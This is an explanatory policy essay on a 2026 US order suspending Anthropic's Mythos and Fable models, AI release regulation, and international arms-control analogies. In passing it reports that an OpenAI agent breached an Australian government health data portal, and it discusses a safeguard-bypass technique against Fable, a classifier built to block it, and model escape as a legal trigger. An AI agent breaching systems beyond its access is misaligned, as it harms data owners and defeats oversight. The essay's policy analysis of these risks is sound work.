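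The two sides disagree about what happened next, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight could do it, including one from Moonshot, a company that no order to Anthropic could affect.

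Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It could not sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

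Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter that let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, kept Fable 5 restricted, and reserved Lutnick's right to change the list at any time. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations regained access this way. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the order entirely, saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

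#### Speed

The government issued its order three days after release. By then, people would have downloaded an open-weight model as popular as gpt-oss about 300,000 times. Undoing the order took 18 days, although Anthropic contested it from the first evening.

#### Legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

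It is much less clear that using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but his order covered every foreign national. Commerce's earlier advice that cloud computing was a service outside the export rules also counts against the order. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States leave out compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens the argument that a rival's ability to distil a model makes access to it an export.

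Rozenshtein still considered the authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

No court ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Dutch dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper also ended without a ruling on the government's power. In the American dispute over gun files, the government argued in 2021 that its rule change meant the suit no longer mattered, according to *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of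 State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023). Officials can thus use a doubtful power several times without a judge ruling on it, if they withdraw each order soon enough.

#### Precision

The order was both too broad and too narrow. Amazon's technique concerned Fable's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos, which only selected defenders could use. It treated allies and adversaries alike, and President Trump refused a British request for an exemption. It barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the fault. Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. The order was too narrow because other companies continued to offer models that could do the same task.

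#### Stated reasons

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk of military intelligence use but not cybersecurity, the reason officials gave in public. The government did not publish the letter, and outsiders read it only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

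Nobody published the evaluation, so other developers could not learn which faults would get a model suspended. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. A regulator could use a similar scale, but should not leave the scoring to the companies it regulates.

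### The law at the end of 2026

#### The United States

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order states that its section on advanced models does not authorise mandatory licensing, so Commerce had to use a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

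The White House finalised the scheme's terms in August without publishing them, and would not name the people who had seen them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The terms were still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The scheme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

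California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Neither law lets the state stop a release on safety grounds. By early June 2026 Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier model safety bill, mentioned in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

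#### The European Union

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under EU law, recalling an AI system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can do this in minutes, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

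The Commission has a better opportunity to act before release. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training compute threshold, and may learn this before training ends. But the Act does not require approval for release, so the Commission would have to examine the model on its own initiative before the developer published the weights.

#### Bills before Congress

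In the summer of 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill combines reports and independent audits with an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

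Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

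Other proposals are less developed. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would impose mandatory requirements where the June order relied on volunteers (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Senate leaders of both parties have discussed requiring developers to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text.

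| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a release | Check on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None | Participation is voluntary, but the terms are secret |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Courts decide penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None | Courts decide penalties |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcing since August | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | EU courts can review decisions |
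| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Temporary order by the Commerce Secretary | Written finding, expiry date, hearing, court review |
| Senate talks | No published text | Yes, extent undecided | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Only through a judge | Judge's approval first |

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. A 2024 bill to create an office that could have barred risky models lapsed the same way. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than it. But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any law will need Republican support.

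### How people can misuse the powers

#### Capture by companies

Companies may seek weak rules, or rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. Trump was due to sign the AI executive order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final order gives it 30 (Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). Nvidia's chief executive likewise lobbied for months before the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips in China.

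The cost of compliance can shut out small companies. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, they take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent at one earning $20 billion. California's law and Anthropic's framework try to avoid this by applying their main duties only to large companies. But a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them, so a revenue threshold can exempt some of the releases that are hardest to correct. A rule could require routine paperwork only from developers above a revenue threshold, and apply its requirements for publishing weights to any developer whose model passes a capability threshold.

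A company may also supply the evidence against a competitor. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also an investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the suspension, and there is no sign that it acted for commercial advantage. A regulator that depends on such reports still needs staff who can check them before it acts.

#### Political pressure

The government and Anthropic were already in conflict before June. Relations broke down when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian". After Lutnick's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving he had been right to expel the company. The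 government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The record does not establish that hostility caused the order. But because the government acted by private letter and kept its evaluation secret, it can't easily prove that hostility played no part.

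Officials can also put pressure on the testers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his shares in the company to take the post. CAISI has little protection against this pressure because it has no permanent basis in law. A statute could give its director a fixed term and set public rules on conflicts of interest. The rules would address concerns about a director's former employer without leaving the decision to the White House.

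#### Surveillance

More precise orders than the one in June would require providers to find out their users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises businesses to identify which employees and contractors with access to restricted models are foreign nationals. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Together, these records would link people's identities to questions they may have asked in confidence about their health, work or politics. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that controls on use make companies judge their customers' intentions, and that their commercial interests may make them unsuited to doing so.

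Legislators can limit the damage to privacy by requiring identity checks only for the most dangerous functions. An independent body could confirm that a user is eligible without revealing their name, and the law could require officials to get a warrant before reading someone's conversations. This would protect most users, but a provider would still have to scan requests for signs of misuse. People can run open-weight models without this surveillance, so a regulator that refuses a release must count the lost privacy among the losses.

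#### Concentration of power

A restriction leaves the capability with those who enforce it and those they favour. Between 26 and 30 June, one cabinet member decided which organisations could use a leading cyber model, and could remove any of them without notice. Under Executive Order 14409, the government also helps developers choose the partners that get early access. The NSA decides which models count as dangerous, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it has its own use for the capabilities it assesses.

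The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system" under the president's sole control. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, however, Congress can override an official's action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Public criteria for early access would constrain the president more, because a hospital or an opposition-run state that met them could challenge a refusal in court.

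### Testing the safeguards

The pending bills contain most of the safeguards that critics of the June order asked for, though some of those safeguards would not have affected the order.

The order lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days the FRONTIER Act would allow for a provisional order. Expiry dates prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent, but they do little about a short order that is wrong from the start. They also carry a risk with unpublished weights. If an order against a hosted model lapses by mistake, the regulator can issue another, but if an order against publication lapses, the developer can publish that day. A provisional order, a final order and one renewal would last 225 days, or just over seven months. Open-weight models follow hosted ones by four to eight months, so a substitute will often be available by then.

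**Narrow triggers.** A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is lower than it looks. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did not use modern AI, caused about $10 billion in damage by the American government's estimate. Anthropic's draft is limited mostly by other words, such as "near-term", which could exclude a serious danger. People improve open-weight models for years after release, so a release may be irreversible from the first day but cause harm only much later. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of an imminent risk has the same problem. For published weights, the legal test should be whether the regulator could still prevent the harm after release, however distant the harm may be.

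The trigger should also require an official to show marginal risk, meaning risk the model adds to what other models already pose. Every model Anthropic tested could repeat Fable's exploit, so an official would probably have failed to show this for Fable. The existence of a way around the safeguards should not be enough to prove danger. Reddie argues that no developer can prevent every such technique, so that standard would rule out any useful model.

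**Standard of proof.** A judge may ask for evidence that a danger is more likely than not. In the earlier worked example, waiting for a test was better than releasing when the probability of danger was above about 7 per cent. A court that required 50 per cent would allow releases with probabilities between those two figures, even though waiting would be better. The law could set a low standard for a short delay and a higher one for a lasting refusal, because a short delay does less harm if the technology turns out to be safe.

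If a regulator needs court approval before acting against a hosted model, harm can happen while the judge is deciding. If a dangerous model carries a 10 per cent chance a year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a three-day wait adds about a 0.08 per cent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of around $800 million. This risk favours the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary act first. But American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. A version of Anthropic's court-approval rule that allowed such orders would therefore lose little time.

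Publishing weights is a planned event, so a judge can rule beforehand, as in American merger law. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and officials who want to stop the merger must ask a court. Developers could give similar notice before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Ordinary hearings would then replace most emergency orders against publication. Because officials would have to prove their case promptly, the notice requirement would also help satisfy the First Amendment's limits on prior restraint.

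A deadline prevents the regulator from blocking a model by never answering, as the State Department nearly did with Defense Distributed. Legislators also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval suits a hosted model, which the regulator can still restrict later. If the developer plans to release the weights, automatic approval could permit an irreversible release because the regulator was short of staff, which is a real danger with an agency as small as CAISI. A judge could instead grant one short extension if the regulator explained which test remained.

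**Written reasons.** If Lutnick had been required to put a finding about Fable in writing, he would have had to identify the fault, and Anthropic could have responded with its tests of other models. But attackers can use published reasons to get around the safeguards. The regulator can therefore give the details to the judge and the developer in confidence, publish a summary, and release the full finding once the developer has repaired the fault.

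**Review after the event.** American courts will sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and such disputes end too quickly for a judge to decide them. But a customer whose access has returned has little reason to keep paying lawyers, as Legion's case shows. A law could require an independent inspector to examine every emergency order within a few months, whether or not anyone had sued, and report to Congress on whether the evidence supported it. This would not help a company while the order was in force, but officials would know that someone outside their department would read the evidence.

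## Agreeing and enforcing controls across borders

A national regulator cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing an equivalent model. Suppose developers in each of three countries independently publish equivalents at an average rate of 0.5 a year. The combined rate is 1.5 a year, so the average wait for the first is 8 months. If one government stops its developers from publishing, the wait rises to 12 months. If a second government joins, it rises to 24 months, and if all three do, none of these developers publishes an equivalent. When a government acts alone, its companies bear the full cost and it gains only 4 months of delay, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

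Governments have overcome this reluctance for several weapons. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted West Germany to have a nuclear bomb, and together they drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agreement is easier when states do not much want the weapon. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it in a country with nuclear weapons, and a treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972. Trade restrictions can also bring in reluctant states. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell certain chemicals to non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied for the United States to join because they would otherwise have lost exports.

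### Three treaties compared

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Bargain | Five states keep nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament; the others renounce them and get help with peaceful uses | Every member gives up chemical weapons and destroys its stocks | Every member gives up biological weapons |
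| Verification | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material | An inspectorate in The Hague checks weapon stocks and chemical plants | None, apart from annual reports that many members do not send |
| Serious breach by a member | North Korea built weapons and left | Syria used nerve gas after joining | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

Under the NPT, states declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, take samples and install cameras and seals. This works because a bomb needs a lot of material. The IAEA assumes a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a state stores its plutonium in many 1-kilogram containers and secretly empties eight, inspectors who open a random fifth of the containers have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one empty (1 − 0.8⁸). If one container were enough for a bomb, the state would need to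 empty only one, and the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Germs and model weights are closer to this second case, because one vial of bacteria or one copy of a file is enough to make more.

Counting declared material does not reveal a secret plant. Iraq passed its inspections while running a hidden weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Most members have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. In 1992 inspectors found from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but other governments could not make it comply. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

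Toxic chemicals such as chlorine have ordinary industrial uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop it, though no member has ever demanded one. International investigators concluded that Syria, which joined in 2013, used the nerve gas sarin in 2017. Russia has used its veto in the UN Security Council to block action against Syria.

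The members of the Biological Weapons Convention never created an inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets and would miss violations, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Members have discussed inspections since then but have not agreed on a system.

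### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm that it has any weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, so the difference between his forecast and today's count cannot all be credited to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

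Only one state, North Korea, has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear member and then built a weapon. This record favours the treaty but may overstate its effect, because states that did not want nuclear weapons gave up little by joining. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted statistically for states' reasons for joining and still found that members were less likely to seek weapons. Their result depends on how well they measured what governments wanted.

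Alliances clearly mattered in some cases. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop work on nuclear weapons. But Britain, France and Pakistan built them although they were American allies. Cost explains less, since North Korea built a bomb despite its poverty, while Sweden and Switzerland, which could have paid for one, gave up the idea.

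Low demand is probably the largest factor, but the treaty also affects demand. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other, and both later joined the NPT. Their interest in weapons had already fallen as relations improved, and the inspections gave each government a reason to keep trusting the other. The treaty seems to have worked mostly by reassuring states that were already inclined to hold back.

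### Whether the nuclear comparison suits AI

Demand for AI among governments and companies is far wider than states' demand for nuclear weapons ever was. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" partly for this reason in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons dominate nuclear politics, whereas AI has uses in every industry and is not itself a weapon.

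The Chemical Weapons Convention partly answers this objection, since chemicals are also general-purpose goods. Inspectors can ask a factory what it does with its chemicals, and a regulator could similarly ask a developer what its model can do and who uses it. Once the developer has published the weights, however, it can no longer identify everyone who uses the model.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input like enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. They consider chips the closest equivalent, but expect smuggling, Chinese manufacture and better methods to weaken control over them. Klyman and Piliero doubt the nuclear comparison overall, but accept that both technologies need a finite physical input. They estimate that the United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Gomes goes further and calls for an international body, much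 like the IAEA, to monitor chips whose activity can be verified. The record of chip controls suggests that they can hinder the training of leading models but not the spread of models already published.

Their remaining objection is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. They allow that a future superintelligence might be an exception. This is a strong objection to a treaty on AI in general, because nobody could say when a state had crossed the threshold. It is weaker against a treaty that covers only one dangerous ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would remain dangerous after better models appeared, much as an old bomb does.

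Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements about conduct, such as the 1972 pact in which the American and Soviet navies agreed not to manoeuvre dangerously near each other. Such agreements do not bind terrorists, because only states sign them.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, including terrorists. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) propose that governments confirm that this covers help from AI. They also propose taxing models according to how much they could contribute to such weapons, and giving trade privileges to responsible developers. Unlike damages, the tax would be due before any harm occurred, when the developer could still pay. But governments would have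 to agree on a figure for each model's risk, which Pan and Cheng concede may be impossible to quantify precisely.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted technology exports. China would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The proposed bans include models trained on what the state calls "core data" and AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

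A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these thresholds with existing models.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations of training compute | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | More efficient training keeps strong models below it |
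| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 | Developers choose the size and can stay just under |
| World top ten in public evaluations | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body and counts measures as varied as usage and training efficiency |

The licence would cover weights, source code and training methods. A Chinese company serving foreign users through an app, website or programming interface is not exporting the model, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, though a company using its own cloud there could get an automatic licence. The rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, and new open-weight releases would get automatic licences.

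The Chinese draft would control the transfer of weights, which nobody can undo. The United States does almost the reverse. It leaves published weights outside export control, but in June it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The Chinese licence would be automatic, however, so for now it would not block any release. It would mainly give officials a record of releases and the means to refuse one later.

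The ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous tools from non-state actors. ChinaTalk interprets the rules on large models as mainly protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property, which would explain why the rules use size and ranking instead of tests for dangerous abilities.

Public consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. One part of the proposal, a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, took effect at once and covered exports already under way. A state broadcaster, repeated in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases within a week. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models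 before the final rule, since it won't cover anything already public. Announcing a restriction months in advance can therefore speed up the spread it is meant to control.

Businesses in importing countries worried about losing access to future models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, describes anxiety among start-ups and research institutions that depend on Chinese models, and thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) notes that Indian companies could keep using models they have downloaded but cannot be sure of getting later ones. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expected the rules to delay or prevent some partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. The scope of the rules was still undecided in December,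 according to *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by the law firm Yulchon for Korean companies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

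Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new restrictions on remote use of American chips. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported.

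None of this limits what developers in either country may publish. The incident channel is also incomplete. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. California's 15-day deadline for most reports would be much too slow to warn another country about a cyberattack in progress.

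Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union already had large nuclear arsenals and lost little by stopping other countries from building their own, but neither the United States nor China is in that position with AI.

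### Who decides and who is shut out

An agreement between two governments leaves out most of the people a failure could hurt. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal belonging to the Australian government, which is not part of the US–China channel.

The NPT let states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and barred other members from acquiring any. In return, it promised those other members negotiations on disarmament and the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA has helped poorer members with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control, and its work helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle. But rich members fund this help largely through voluntary contributions, and South Africa is still the only African country with a working nuclear power station. The world's nuclear arsenals have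 shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, though none of the five recognised nuclear states has given up its weapons.

An exception did further damage in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons. States that had renounced nuclear weapons to qualify for such trade saw India receive the same access without doing so. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

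Countries start from even more unequal positions in AI. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. A restriction on open weights therefore burdens most other countries more than it burdens the countries writing the rule. Pan and Cheng want any UN scheme to examine developing countries' access to peaceful uses.

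Guaranteed access to hosted models could serve as compensation, much as many states receive reactor fuel in return for not enriching uranium. But a promise from one supplier is weak, as the June order against Anthropic showed when it cut off allied countries in an evening. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supplies fail for reasons beyond their control. Several governments could similarly run a leading model together and agree in advance when they may withdraw access, though every additional site with the weights would be another place to steal them from.

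Access now tends to depend on political ties. China's draft offers easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and the new American chip rule makes exceptions for companies with American headquarters. Poorer countries would have more reason to accept a limit if access depended on following a safety rule that also bound the suppliers.

### What a narrow agreement would need

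Suppose the United States and China agreed only that neither would let its developers publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen. Both have reason to fear such a model, since an epidemic would not stay in the country where it started.

Such a promise would be easier to check than a limit on training, because publication is visible to everyone and any government can download the model and test it. But by then the breach is irreversible, so the check has to come before publication. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month, since making it into a weapon takes time, whereas people can use a published model the same day.

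Kimi K3 provides a partial precedent. British and American testers published their assessment of the hosted version four days before Moonshot released the weights. An agreement could require leading developers to provide hosted access for a minimum period, perhaps 30 days, before releasing any weights. Moonshot's hosted model still had its safeguards, so developers would also have to give foreign testers a version that does not refuse requests. Testers could use it at the developer's premises so that the weights do not leave.

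Two governments that agree to test AI models before release will not want to show each other their questions about dangerous pathogens. Each could run its own secret test and announce only whether the model passed. A model could be released only if it passed both tests. Suppose the tests' errors are independent. If each test wrongly passes 20 per cent of dangerous models, only 4 per cent would pass both. But if each wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe models, together they would block 19 per cent. Either government could also fail a rival's model to hold it back, so the agreement would need a way to appeal, such as a retest by scientists from a third country.

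Each government also needs power over its own companies. Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. China could use its registration system and licences to stop a company from publishing model weights. The United States has no law that clearly lets officials do this, so it could not reliably keep a promise to prevent such releases until Congress passed a law that survived a free-speech challenge.

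Finally, the agreement would have to say what happens after a breach. A duty to warn would be more useful than retaliation, since an injured side that published a dangerous model of its own would make matters worse. The country responsible for the breach would immediately tell every government what the model can do, so that suppliers of synthetic DNA and public health agencies could prepare. Other countries with capable developers would also have to join before long. In the example of three equal suppliers, the one left outside the agreement would still publish an equivalent model within two years on average.
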